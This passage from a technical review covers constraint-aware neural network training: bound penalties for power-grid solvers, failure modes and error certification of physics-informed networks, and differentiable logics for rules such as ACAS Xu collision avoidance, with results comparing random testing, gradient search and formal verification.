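| Generator voltage, no bound penalty | 1.09 | 0.50 | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| Generator voltage, bound penalty | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

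The study reports that the active power bound fell by at least 55%, but its results show a reduction of about 45% on the 57-bus and 300-bus grids. The 55% figure matches the share of the bound that remained on those grids. The generator voltage bounds fell much further, to 0.10 or less on every grid.

Giraud and colleagues also verified the networks on smaller ranges of demand. As the range shrank, nearly all of the power network's bounds approached zero, and at most 5% of any original bound remained. The voltage network's bounds stayed large even on very small ranges. At the narrowest setting, every load is fixed at 80% of its maximum, so the domain is a single scenario whose violation can be calculated directly. A large bound close to that point therefore reflects the approximations more than the network, and Giraud and colleagues call these bounds loose.

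Because the bound penalty is a sum, training can reduce it by lowering the bounds for many limits while leaving a few large. For the voltage network on the 118-bus grid, over 70% of the generator limits had a bound below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator's bound was 10.83%. A penalty on the largest bound alone would target that generator, much as the 2022 method targeted the exact worst case.

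### The cost in accuracy and training time

The power network had the same optimality score with and without the bound penalty on every grid. This score measures how close the cost of the network's settings comes to the optimum. Training with the penalty took between 10% less and 1% more time than training without it.

The bound penalty had a greater downside for the voltage network. Each cell in the table gives the result without the penalty, then with it. The balance columns show how well the predicted voltages meet the demand at individual buses.

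| Grid | Optimality (%) | Active balance (%) | Reactive balance (%) | Training time (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 97.2; 97.2 | 98.7; 98.4 | 96.6; 96.5 | 1.39; 1.55 |
| 118 buses | 99.9; 98.8 | 98.5; 98.4 | 97.6; 97.4 | 1.33; 1.51 |
| 300 buses | 97.8; 95.8 | 95.4; 96.0 | 93.5; 94.7 | 5.94; 7.95 |
| 793 buses | 97.4; 98.8 | 89.5; 84.9 | 81.7; 72.0 | 19.88; 28.32 |

Training took 12% longer on the 57-bus grid and 42% longer on the 793-bus grid. The optimality score fell by up to two percentage points on two grids and rose on the largest. The largest grid also had the largest loss in power balance, with the reactive score falling from 81.7% to 72.0%. This makes its better optimality score less valuable, since low-cost settings must still deliver the right power to each bus.

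An operator can fix some of the remaining violations after prediction. Generator settings can be controlled directly, so software can lower any value above a limit to that limit, as in the water heater. This doesn't work for voltages and line currents, because they follow from the physics of the whole grid, so some learned solvers include a correction step. In the first version of their study, Giraud and colleagues used a conventional solver to find the permitted settings closest to each prediction. For the voltage network on the 793-bus grid, the corrected settings cost 84% more than the optimum without the bound penalty and 41% more with it. Without the bound penalty, the correction took only 7.5% less time than solving the original problem, which removed nearly all of the speed gain the network was meant to provide.

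## Solving differential equations with a penalty on residuals

A differential equation relates an unknown function to its own rates of change. Engineers usually solve one numerically, on a grid or mesh. In a physics-informed neural network, the network is the candidate solution. It takes a position and a time as inputs and outputs the solution's value there. The training loss penalises how far the network is from satisfying the equation at the collocation points. The sampled penalty supplemented a data loss in the earlier cases, but here there may be no data, so training relies almost entirely on the penalty.

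The main attraction of this method is speed after training. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024) cite an equation for the spread of contaminants in groundwater that takes about 60 seconds to solve with a conventional solver and 0.0027 seconds with a trained network.

### The loss for the heat equation

Consider a wire that runs from x = −1 to x = 1, with both ends held at temperature zero. Let u(x, t) be its temperature at position x and time t. The heat equation requires ∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x², so the wire cools wherever its temperature profile curves downwards. The residual is the difference between the two sides:

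r(x, t) = ∂u/∂t − ∂²u/∂x².

The constraint is that the residual r is zero everywhere. It can be written as g ≥ 0 with g = −|r|, so |r| is the size of the violation.

If the wire starts with the profile cos(πx/2), the true temperature decays at a rate of π²/4, or about 2.47. A network that outputs e^(−2t) · cos(πx/2) has the right values at the start and at both ends, but its output decays too slowly. Its residual is 0.47 · e^(−2t) · cos(πx/2), which reaches 0.47 in the middle of the wire at t = 0.

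The training loss is

loss = (1/nᵣ) · Σ r(xᵢ, tᵢ)² + (λ/nₑ) · Σ (u(xⱼ, tⱼ) − h(xⱼ, tⱼ))².

The first sum runs over nᵣ collocation points inside the domain. The second runs over nₑ points at the start time or at the ends of the wire, where h is the required temperature. The software that computes gradients for training also computes the derivatives in r exactly. The network needs smooth units, usually the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), because rectified linear units would make the second derivative zero almost everywhere and so remove that term from r. If measurements are available, a third sum penalises the difference between them and the network's output.

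### Networks with no training loss and an unlimited residual

Doumèche and colleagues prove two theorems about this loss. The first concerns an object that slows down under friction. With mass and friction both equal to 1, its position u(t) satisfies u″ + u′ = 0. Suppose a camera recorded position 0 at t = 0.2 and position 1 at t = 0.8, and the collocation points are the eleven times 0, 0.1, …, 1. A network with a single tanh unit can compute

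u(t) = ½ + ½ · tanh(p · (t − 0.45)).

For a large p, the object rests at 0, jumps to 1 around t = 0.45, and rests there. An object at rest satisfies the equation, so the residual is almost zero at all eleven points, but it is very large during the jump.

| p | Largest residual at the eleven points | Average squared residual over the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 270,000 |
| 200 | 0.0003 | 2.1 million |
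| 400 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³⁷ | 270 million |

The theorem holds for any finite set of collocation points, provided that at least two observations differ and each layer has at least n − 1 units, where n is the number of observations. Under these conditions, there is a sequence of networks whose training loss tends to zero while the average squared residual over the domain tends to infinity. If there are many noisy observations, these networks have a lower training loss than the true trajectory, because only the networks pass through every observation.

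The second theorem gives the same result for the heat equation without measurements, when each layer has at least four units. The network predicts the right temperature for the wire at t = 0, but its prediction drops to zero before the first collocation time. Zero temperature satisfies the equation and the conditions at both ends of the wire, so the loss at the sampled points tends to zero.

Placing the points on a grid doesn't help, and neither does using quasi-random points, which fill a domain more evenly than random ones. Any finite set of points leaves gaps, and the jump can fit inside one. Adding points narrows the gaps, but a larger p can make the jump narrow enough to fit. The argument extends to every equation that a locally constant function satisfies, including those for advection, waves, electromagnetism and fluid flow.

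In *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026) prove that a candidate solution can be changed by any amount at any unsampled point inside the domain without changing the loss. The change is a multiple of a smooth function that equals 1 at that point and whose value and relevant derivatives are zero at every sampled point. As they acknowledge, a given network may be unable to represent that function, whereas the examples of Doumèche and colleagues are ordinary tanh networks.

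Both theorems of Doumèche and colleagues show that such networks exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Since the weights must grow without limit, training that starts from small weights may never come close to such a network.

### What training finds in practice

Some training runs end in a milder version of this failure. In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) trained networks with four layers of 128 tanh units on standard test problems, including the convection equation ∂u/∂t + 50 · ∂u/∂x = 0, which moves a sine wave at speed 50. For this equation, the network learned to output zero over most of the domain, much like the cold wire in the second theorem. The loss fell on the 400 collocation points but stayed high on 10,000 random test points, and plots show that the residual dips at the collocation points. The true solution completes a cycle every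 0.126 units of time, so a grid of 20 by 20 points has only two or three points per cycle.

Earlier studies had blamed such failures on local minima or low numerical precision. Andersen and Matsubara tested the second explanation with the wave equation. In double precision, training succeeded on a grid of 10,201 points but failed on a grid of 144. Their own explanation does not fit every case. On the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how the components of an alloy separate, the training and test losses stayed close even though the solution was poor. Higher precision fixed the solution, so they classify this failure as an optimisation problem.

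They then tried three extra penalties on the convection equation. Penalties on the squared weights and on the gradient of the residual both removed the failure. The gradient penalty, which discourages narrow dips in the residual at the collocation points, worked best. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights stopped the overfitting but left a large error. The table compares the gradient penalty with training without an extra penalty, both in double precision. Errors are relative to the size of the solution.

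| Equation | Points, no extra penalty | Mean error | Points, gradient penalty | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 10,403 | 0.0059 | 800 | 0.000005 |
| Reaction | 10,403 | 0.027 | 456 | 0.00001 |
| Wave | 10,504 | 0.0080 | 444 | 0.0004 |
| Allen–Cahn | 10,504 | 0.016 | 4,396 | 0.0001 |

The gradient penalty roughly doubles the computation per step, but training needs far fewer points and converges faster. It still gives no guarantee, because it too acts only at the collocation points. In the friction example with p = 400, the gradient of the residual is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at the nearest points, so the jump adds almost nothing to the penalty. Doumèche and colleagues make the same point about sampled penalties on derivatives in general.

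### A penalty on the weights that shrinks slowly

A penalty on the squared weights rules out these sequences, because it doesn't depend on the collocation points. Doumèche and colleagues prove that the size of the weights limits every derivative of a tanh network. With two hidden layers, for example, the second derivatives can grow at most like the fifth power of the size of the weights. Limiting the weights therefore limits how far the residual can change between points.

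The penalty must shrink as the number of points grows, or it would permanently favour small weights over accurate ones. It must also shrink slowly, or the weights could grow faster than the gaps close. Let n be the smaller of nᵣ and nₑ. The theorem sets the coefficient of the penalty to n^(−κ), with

κ = 1 / (12 + 4H · (1 + (2 + H) · q)).

H is the number of hidden layers and q is the degree of the equation, which is the largest number of factors plus derivatives in any term. In the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, u · ∂u/∂x has two factors and one derivative, and ∂²u/∂x² has one factor and two derivatives. Both total 3, so q = 3. With two hidden layers, the denominator is 12 + 8 · 13 = 116.

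At a million points, the coefficient is therefore 10^(−6/116), or about 0.89. Reducing it to 0.5 would take 2¹¹⁶ points, roughly 8 × 10³⁴. The heat equation also has degree 3, so the same numbers apply.

At a million points, the theorem prescribes a coefficient of 0.89, which is too large to be useful. The starting temperature that Doumèche and colleagues use for the wire is a bell curve about 0.58 high. A small network with two hidden layers can reproduce it exactly with weights and biases whose squares sum to 6.6, which adds 5.8 to the loss. A network that outputs zero everywhere misses the curve by at most 0.58, so with λ = 1 its total loss is at most 0.33. The penalty would therefore make the zero network score better than the one with the correct starting temperature.

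Doumèche and colleagues note that their exponent comes from inequalities for a very broad class of equations, and that smaller penalties should be enough for particular ones. In their experiment they used an exponent of ½, which the theorem doesn't cover and which gives a coefficient of 0.01 for 10,000 points. In practice, they suggest using the smallest coefficient that keeps the loss on fresh points close to the training loss.

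According to the theorem, the average squared residual, together with the errors on the boundary and on any measurements, approaches the lowest value that a network of the given size can reach as the number of sampled points goes to infinity. The theorem assumes that training finds the minimum of the penalised loss. It gives no figure for a finite number of points, and it does not limit the largest residual.

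The experiment also shows when a soft constraint is better than a hard one. The true function was e^(t−x) + 0.1 · cos(2πx), but the equation described only the first term. With 17 or more noisy observations, the network was more accurate than the exact solution of the equation. A hard constraint would have prevented the network from learning the second term.

### Sampled maxima and verified bounds for four equations

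Eiras and colleagues bounded the largest residual over the whole domain by extending bound propagation, the method used for the power grid networks, to a network's derivatives. To tighten the bounds, their software repeatedly splits the region with the largest gap between the verified bound and the sampled values. Bounding the residual took two million splits per equation on a laptop.

The table gives squared residuals, as in the study, for networks that take position and time as inputs. The last column gives the mean error of the network's solution, measured against a reference solution.

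| Equation | Largest of 10,000 samples | Largest of a million samples | Verified bound | Time (days) | Solution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (simplified fluid flow) | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3.2 | 0.0006 |
| Schrödinger (quantum mechanics) | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 | 0.0017 |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 | 0.0079 |
| Diffusion–sorption (groundwater) | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 | 0.099 |

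The groundwater network shows that residuals can be large between sampled points in practice. The largest squared residual at 10,000 random points was 0.0011, but a sample of a million points found a peak of 21.09, about 19,000 times as large. By the formula for clean random tests, the first sample showed only that at most 0.03% of the domain had a higher residual, with 95% confidence, which is compatible with that peak. The verified bound of 21.34 shows that the larger sample came close to the true maximum.

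For Burgers' equation, the true maximum lies between 0.018 and 0.103. For the Schrödinger equation, the bound is about seven times the sampled maximum. Training took between 13 and 24 minutes for the three networks with a reported time, and verification took hundreds of times as long. Stopping verification early would have made the bounds much weaker. After 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), the bound for Burgers' equation was still 13, compared with 178 for a general-purpose version of bound propagation and 2,780 for interval arithmetic.

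The conditions at the start time and on the boundary were easier to check because they involve only one free input. For Burgers' equation, the software took two minutes to compute an upper bound of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ on the squared error in the starting values. The largest squared error found by sampling was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Eiras and colleagues expect looser bounds for equations with higher derivatives and for problems that need larger networks.

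### Moving the points to where the residual is large

Many designers change the collocation points during training. *Physics-informed neural networks for form-finding of unilateral membrane structures* (2026), which computes the shapes of tensioned or compressed surfaces, periodically draws new ones at random.

Adaptive methods use the residual to choose the points. *R-PINN* (2025) describes two common types. Adaptive refinement periodically adds points where the residual is largest. Adaptive distribution redraws the points, with more of them where the residual is high. Suppose a steep front covers 1% of the domain and the residual there is 100 times as large as elsewhere. Of 1,000 points drawn uniformly, about 10 would land on the front. If the probability of choosing a point were proportional to its residual, about 500 would.

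Recent studies report gains from distributing the sampled points adaptively. *Adaptive Domain Decomposition for Finite Basis Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) reports better predictions with this approach. *Adaptive Data Harvesting for Efficient Neural Network Learning with Universal Constraints* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to mix existing sampling methods, and reports faster convergence and more accurate solutions than with uniform, quasi-random or adaptive distribution sampling. The benefit depends on the problem. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) considers evenly spread random points sufficient for most of its applications and recommends adaptive refinement for steep gradients and kinks.

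Concentrating the points can also cause overfitting, which *Efficient Global-Local Fusion Sampling for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) links to the clusters that adaptive refinement produces. *Diversity-Aware Adaptive Collocation for Physics-Informed Neural Networks via Sparse QUBO Optimization* (2026) reserves a share of the points as evenly spread anchors, because refinement can neglect the rest of the domain. According to *Stabilized Adaptive Loss and Residual-Based Collocation for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), adaptive points alone may improve the regions with high residuals while the overall optimisation remains unstable.

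Adaptive sampling cannot replace verification, because it chooses new points from a set of candidates at which the software has evaluated the residual. If no candidate lands on a peak, those values don't show that more points are needed there. The 10,000 samples from the groundwater network would have missed the peak in this way if used as candidates. The splitting procedure of Eiras and colleagues also concentrates on difficult regions, but it computes a proven bound for every region, so it cannot overlook one.

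### From a small residual to a small error

A network with a small residual is not always close to the equation's solution. A network can also be close to the solution on average despite a large residual at some points. The Allen–Cahn network above has a residual of about 3.3 at its worst point, but its mean error is below 0.01. For Burgers' equation, Eiras and colleagues compared networks from different stages of training and found that those with a smaller maximum residual tended to have a smaller maximum error, but their method does not prove a link between the two.

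For a linear equation with true solution v, the error u − v of a network u satisfies the same equation with the residual as its source term. If the equation is v′ = −5v and the network has the correct starting value and a residual of at most 0.01, the error never exceeds 0.01/5 = 0.002, because the equation damps earlier errors. The equation v′ = 5v amplifies them, so the same residual only limits the error at time t to 0.002 · (e^(5t) − 1), which is about 44 at t = 2. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) lists growth over time, ill-conditioning and near-resonance among the reasons why a modest residual can produce a large error.

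*Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liu, Huang and Protopapas, 2023) turns this reasoning into algorithms that compute error bounds for most linear ordinary differential equations, some nonlinear ones and first-order linear partial differential equations. The bounds apply to any network, even an untrained one, because they use only the equation and the residual. They assume that the network matches the starting values exactly, which a suitable formula for its output can ensure. The simplest algorithm needs the largest residual over the whole domain but estimates it on a fine grid, so its bound may be wrong if that estimate is too low.

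For some equations, even a verified bound on the residual would not limit the error. Doumèche and colleagues give the example x · u′(x) = 0 on the interval from −1 to 1, with u(1) = 1. The only smooth solution is the constant 1. The network tanh(px) is close to 1 for positive x and close to −1 for negative x, so its error is about 2 on half of the domain. Its average squared residual is about 0.2/p, which tends to zero as p grows. The largest residual stays at 0.45 for every p, so bounding the maximum would detect this failure. But other functions have a residual of at most 0.1 everywhere and an error of any size. Their slope is 0.1/x as x approaches zero, and their total change grows without limit the closer to zero this slope continues.

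Doumèche and colleagues prove that, for linear equations with a sufficiently smooth solution, adding a penalty on the network's derivatives restores convergence to the true solution. This result also applies in the limit where the number of points and the size of the network both grow without bound.

An error bound for a particular trained network requires a stability constant, a number C such that the error is at most C times the largest residual. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) derives such estimates for several equations and combines them with verified bounds on the residual. For example, Poisson's equation on the unit square fixes the sum of the solution's second derivatives in the two directions. If the residual is at most R, the function R · x(1 − x)/2 curves downwards at least as strongly as the residual can make the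 error curve. By the maximum principle, the error is at most this function plus the largest error on the boundary. The function is at most R/8, so C is 1/8. With a verified residual of 0.0321 and a negligible boundary error, the network's solution is within about 0.0040 of the true solution.

| Equation | Verified residual | Verified boundary or starting error | Proved bound on solution error | Reference error | Verification time (min) |
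|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.032 | 0.00002 | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 45 |
| Heat | 0.0032 | 0.0003 | 0.0035 | 0.0027 | 35 |
| Wave | 0.00007 | 0.00009 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 37 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.0007 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 50 |
| Elasticity | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 83 |

The proved bounds are at most 2.3 times the reference errors, which come from comparison with an exact or numerical solution. The problems are easier than those of Eiras and colleagues. The Allen–Cahn example has 100 times as much diffusion as theirs, which makes the solution smoother. It is also the only one of the five examples that uses a trained physics-informed network. The others use extreme learning machines, whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so a least-squares calculation can set the output weights.

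The bounds are looser for harder equations. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear equation with adjustable stiffness, the proved bound was about 50 times the reference error at the lowest stiffness and 190 times at the highest, even over a single unit of time. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) derives lower bounds on the error as well as upper ones, and the difference between them shows how much the upper bound could overestimate the error.

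Anwer and colleagues avoid the gap between points by having their networks predict values at the nodes of a mesh, with straight-line interpolation determining every value in between. They can then compute an interval that contains the true solution at a chosen point, provided a separate bound on the mesh error is available. For a single linear problem, an exact correction of the network's output gives the conventional mesh solution, and they claim no advantage over computing that solution directly. They see a use for the method when one network is used for many loads or shapes and an approximate correction is enough.

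## Training networks on logical safety rules

Each constraint so far has been a single inequality or equation, but safety rules for vehicles and aircraft often combine conditions with "and", "or" and "if … then". A differentiable logic translates such a rule into one number that measures how badly a network breaks it, and training can reduce that number like any other penalty.

### A rule for avoiding collisions

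Much of this research uses ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. According to *Reluplex* (2017), the system looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, until researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

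Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover a continuous input domain. The benchmark therefore consists of ten rules for a verifier to prove or disprove. Under the third, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. "Directly ahead" means 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. The rule applies only when the headings are nearly opposite, the aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds the two would meet in less than a second.

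### From words to arithmetic

DL2, short for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics", translates a true statement into zero and a false one into a positive number. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) summarises its translation rules. In these rules, a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), "and" becomes a sum and "or" becomes a product. The rule for a strict comparison, a < b, also adds a small constant when a = b, but the examples below omit it.

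Take the conclusion of the collision rule first. Clear of conflict must not have the lowest score, so at least one of the four turns must score lower. Let c be the score for clear of conflict and t₁ to t₄ the scores for the turns. The conclusion is "t₁ < c or t₂ < c or t₃ < c or t₄ < c", and its loss is

max(0, t₁ − c) · max(0, t₂ − c) · max(0, t₃ − c) · max(0, t₄ − c).

Suppose that at one input c is 1.0 and the turns score 1.2, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.0. The system advises clear of conflict, which breaks the rule, and the loss is 0.2 · 0.5 · 0.5 · 1.0 = 0.05. Among the turns, the gradient is steepest for the one that scores 1.2, so training pushes hardest on the turn that is closest to being advised. At another input, the first turn scores 0.8 and the other scores are the same. The system advises that turn, so the rule holds, and the loss is zero because its first factor is zero.

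The seventh rule uses "and" to forbid both strong turns when the vertical separation is large. Strong left must not have the lowest score, and strong right must not either. The loss for each half is a product like the one above, and the total loss is their sum, which is zero only if both halves hold.

DL2 translates "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q". In the collision rule, P is a list of seven limits joined by "and", so "not P" means that at least one limit fails. This adds seven factors to the product. The two factors for distance are max(0, ρ − 1500) and max(0, 1800 − ρ), where ρ is in feet. At 2,000 feet the second factor is zero, so the loss is zero whatever the network advises. This is correct because the rule doesn't apply at that distance.

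Inside the region, however, the two distance factors distort the loss by making the same bad advice count less near the edge. Their product is 22,500 at 1,650 feet but 299 at 1,501 feet, about 75 times smaller. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, avoid this by treating P as a box from which they choose the constraint points and translating only Q into a loss.

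### Other logics

Fuzzy logics give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. They differ in how they compute "and". Gödel logic takes the smaller of the two values, product logic multiplies them, and Łukasiewicz logic uses max(0, a + b − 1). If two statements have the values 0.4 and 0.5, the Łukasiewicz "and" is 0 and stays at 0 if either value rises slightly, so training gets no signal to raise either value. The Gödel "and" is 0.4 and depends only on the lower value.

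Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, propose a logic whose values can be any number, with zero or less counting as true. Its "or" is a smooth version of the minimum and its "and" a smooth version of the maximum:

a or b = −(1/p) · ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

a and b = (1/p) · ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

These get closer to the exact minimum and maximum as p increases. The table compares the new logic with DL2 and with product logic, an example of a fuzzy logic.

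| | DL2 | Product logic | Quantitative linear logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 0 or less |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | no fixed translation | a − b |
| X and Y | X + Y | X · Y | smooth maximum |
| X or Y | X · Y | X + Y − X · Y | smooth minimum |
| If X then Y | "not X, or Y" | min(1, Y/X) | Y − X |

*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no logic can have an "and" with all three of these desirable properties: improving either part improves the whole, "X and X" equals X, and the grouping of three or more parts does not matter. The smooth maximum lacks the second property.

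### Whether a good value means that the rule holds at that input

A logic is sound if the network obeys the rule at every input where the logic gives a value in its "true" range. For DL2, the value is zero exactly when the rule holds. A small positive value is a poor measure of how close the network is to obeying the rule, because multiplying all five scores in the example by 10 would raise the loss from 0.05 to 500 without changing the advice. In a fuzzy logic, 1 means true, but *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) notes that it is hard to decide where between 0 and 1 the false values begin.

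For quantitative linear logic, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues prove soundness only for an infinite p, but training uses a finite one. For example, at the input that breaks the collision rule, the four comparisons have the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. With p = 5, the smooth minimum is 0.12, which correctly counts as false. With p = 1, it is −0.88, which counts as true even though the system gives the forbidden advice.

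A margin corrects this error. With n alternatives, the smooth minimum is at most ln(n)/p below the exact one, so with four alternatives and p = 5, a smooth minimum below −0.28 proves that the rule holds at that input. The smooth maximum needs no margin, because it is never below the exact one.

"If … then" also has an unusual meaning in this logic, where it requires the conclusion to be at least as true as the condition. If the condition has the value −3 and the conclusion −1, both are true, but the implication has the value 2 and counts as false. A designer who wants the ordinary meaning has to write "not X, or Y".

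Translating a rule into a loss can also introduce mistakes. The 2025 framework's overview of logics lists DL2's "and" as a product and its "or" as a sum, the reverse of the definition. With those rules, a loss of zero for "X and Y" would mean only that at least one of them holds. Affeldt and colleagues checked the properties of several logics with a proof assistant, a program that accepts only complete proofs, and corrected errors in earlier publications. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that training and verification may use different versions of even a simple rule, and they recommend generating both versions from a single text.

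Even if the logic is sound, a loss of zero means only that the network satisfies the rule at the inputs where the software evaluated the loss. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues state that they have no bound linking the measured loss to satisfaction of the rule.

### Random points and a search for the worst input

The designer can draw constraint points at random from the region where the rule applies, or search that region for points where the rule's loss is high. The usual search method is projected gradient descent. It holds the network's weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each input value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss and puts any value that has left the region back on its boundary. After perhaps 20 steps from each of several random starts, it returns the point with the highest loss it found. Adversarial training repeats this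 search throughout training and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the points it returns.

The advantage of searching grows with the number of inputs. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each of which may change by up to 0.1, and each pixel raises or lowers a score by the amount of its change. Random changes mostly cancel, so the score typically moves by about 1.6. The search moves every pixel by the full 0.1 in the harmful direction, which changes the score by 78.4.

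A search that finds no violation still does not prove that none exists, because it follows the slope of the loss from its starting point. The network with the narrow bump, described earlier, is flat everywhere else, so a search that starts outside the bump never moves. Even with 80 random starts, the chance that any lands on the bump is below 1%.

The loss can also be flat because of how it is defined, rather than because of the network. DL2's loss is zero wherever the rule holds, so a search that starts at such an input has no slope to follow, even if a violation is close by. Quantitative linear logic keeps a slope there because its values continue below zero.

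### The same networks under three tests

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues tested their networks with random points, with gradient search and with a verifier. They used three sets of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes and shoes) and 340 photographs of dice. In each case the rule has to hold for every image within a small distance of a test image, with a limit on the change in each pixel. The four rules in the table are:

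- **Clothes and shoes:** for a picture of a garment, the correct class must score higher than every type of footwear, and the reverse for footwear (pixel changes up to 0.1).
- **Threshold:** the score of the correct digit must be at least 0.7 (changes up to 0.1).
- **Top score:** the correct digit must keep the highest score (changes up to 0.2).
- **Dice:** the network must report exactly one face from each pair of opposite faces (changes up to 4/255).

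The random column gives the share of random points that obey the rule. The search columns give the share of test images for which the search found no violation. The first search uses the logic used in training, and the second uses quantitative linear logic (QLL). The verified column gives the share of images, from a random subset of the test set, for which the verifier proved the rule for all permitted changes. "Undecided" means the verifier timed out after 30 seconds. All figures are percentages averaged over repeated training runs, and the QLL rows use p = 5.

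| Rule | Training | Accuracy | Random | Search, own logic | Search, QLL | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes and shoes | No rule | 87.4 | 99.9 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | QLL | 85.2 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Threshold | No rule | 97.6 | 99.9 | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| | DL2 | 97.6 | 100 | 100 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
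| | QLL | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| Top score | No rule | 97.6 | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| | Gödel | 97.5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | QLL | 96.1 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Dice | No rule | 83.8 | 90.6 | – | 25.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| | DL2 | 83.7 | 93.8 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| | QLL | 82.5 | 95.9 | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 5.9 |

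Testing at random points barely distinguishes the networks. The network trained without any rule and the one trained with QLL both obey the clothes rule at 99.9% of random points, but the verifier proved the rule for 19% of images with the network trained without any rule and 87% with the QLL network.

A search can be almost as misleading if it uses the wrong loss. For the network trained with Gödel logic, a search using Gödel logic found no violation for 94.7% of images. The same search using QLL found none for only 0.3%, and the verifier found a violation for at least 99% of the images it checked. On the threshold rule, the DL2 search found no violations for the DL2 network, but the verifier found one for about 47% of the images it checked. These searches used only two or three random starts, and more starts would probably have found more violations.

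The QLL search was much more accurate for the QLL networks. On the clothes rule, it found no violation for 99.0% of images, and the verifier found one for only about 0.8% of its subset. Most of the remaining difference comes from cases the verifier left undecided. The search may be correct on those cases, but it can't prove that they satisfy the rule.

### What explains the difference between the logics

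The threshold rule is a single comparison without "and" or "or", so the way a logic combines conditions cannot affect the result. Yet only 24.2% of images were verified with DL2, compared with 93.4% with QLL. STL, a logic adapted from control engineering whose values, like QLL's, can go below zero, also gave 93.4%. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the range of values and the slope that remains once the threshold is met. Training with QLL or STL keeps pushing the score past the threshold, which builds a margin, and the search used in training can keep finding nearby violations.

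A DL2 loss with an added margin, like the ε in the heater's penalty, might therefore close much of the gap on this rule, but the study did not test one. On the top-score rule, which joins several comparisons with "and", QLL also did far better than STL, which had no verified images. How the logics combine conditions may matter there, although the researchers could not separate its effect from that of the range of values.

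QLL reduced accuracy moderately, by 2.2 percentage points on the clothes rule, 1.5 on the top-score rule and 1.3 on the dice rule. With p = 1 instead of 5, 97.4% of images passed verification on the clothes rule, and accuracy fell by 3 points. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points for the 46.0% on the top-score rule. The dice test set has only 68 images.

The researchers kept the networks very small to make verification feasible, and describe the experiments as purely demonstrative. Training all the networks took almost four days, and verification took almost nine. Each proof covers only the region around one test image, so a new image needs a new proof.

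The 2025 framework has results for random points and gradient search, but none for a verifier. In one test, the scores for a handwritten digit had to stay within 0.05 of their original values when each pixel changed by up to 0.3. The other tests use a small network that steers a gliding drone by shifting its centre of mass. One rule requires the network's output to stay in the middle of its range when the drone is near its planned path, and another limits how fast the output can change.

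| Task and rule | Training | Accuracy or error | Random (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, stable scores | No rule | 99.3% | 85.6 | 0.5 |
| | DL2 | 97.0% | 98.1 | 92.4 |
| | Fuzzy logic | 86.3% | 99.2 | 92.2 |
| Drone, middle range | No rule | 0.00036 | 23.4 | 0 |
| | DL2 | 0.00104 | 100 | 95.3 |
| Drone, slow change | No rule | 0.00036 | 57.8 | 0 |
| | DL2 | 0.00185 | 100 | 71.9 |
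| | Fuzzy logic | 0.00217 | 100 | 93.8 |

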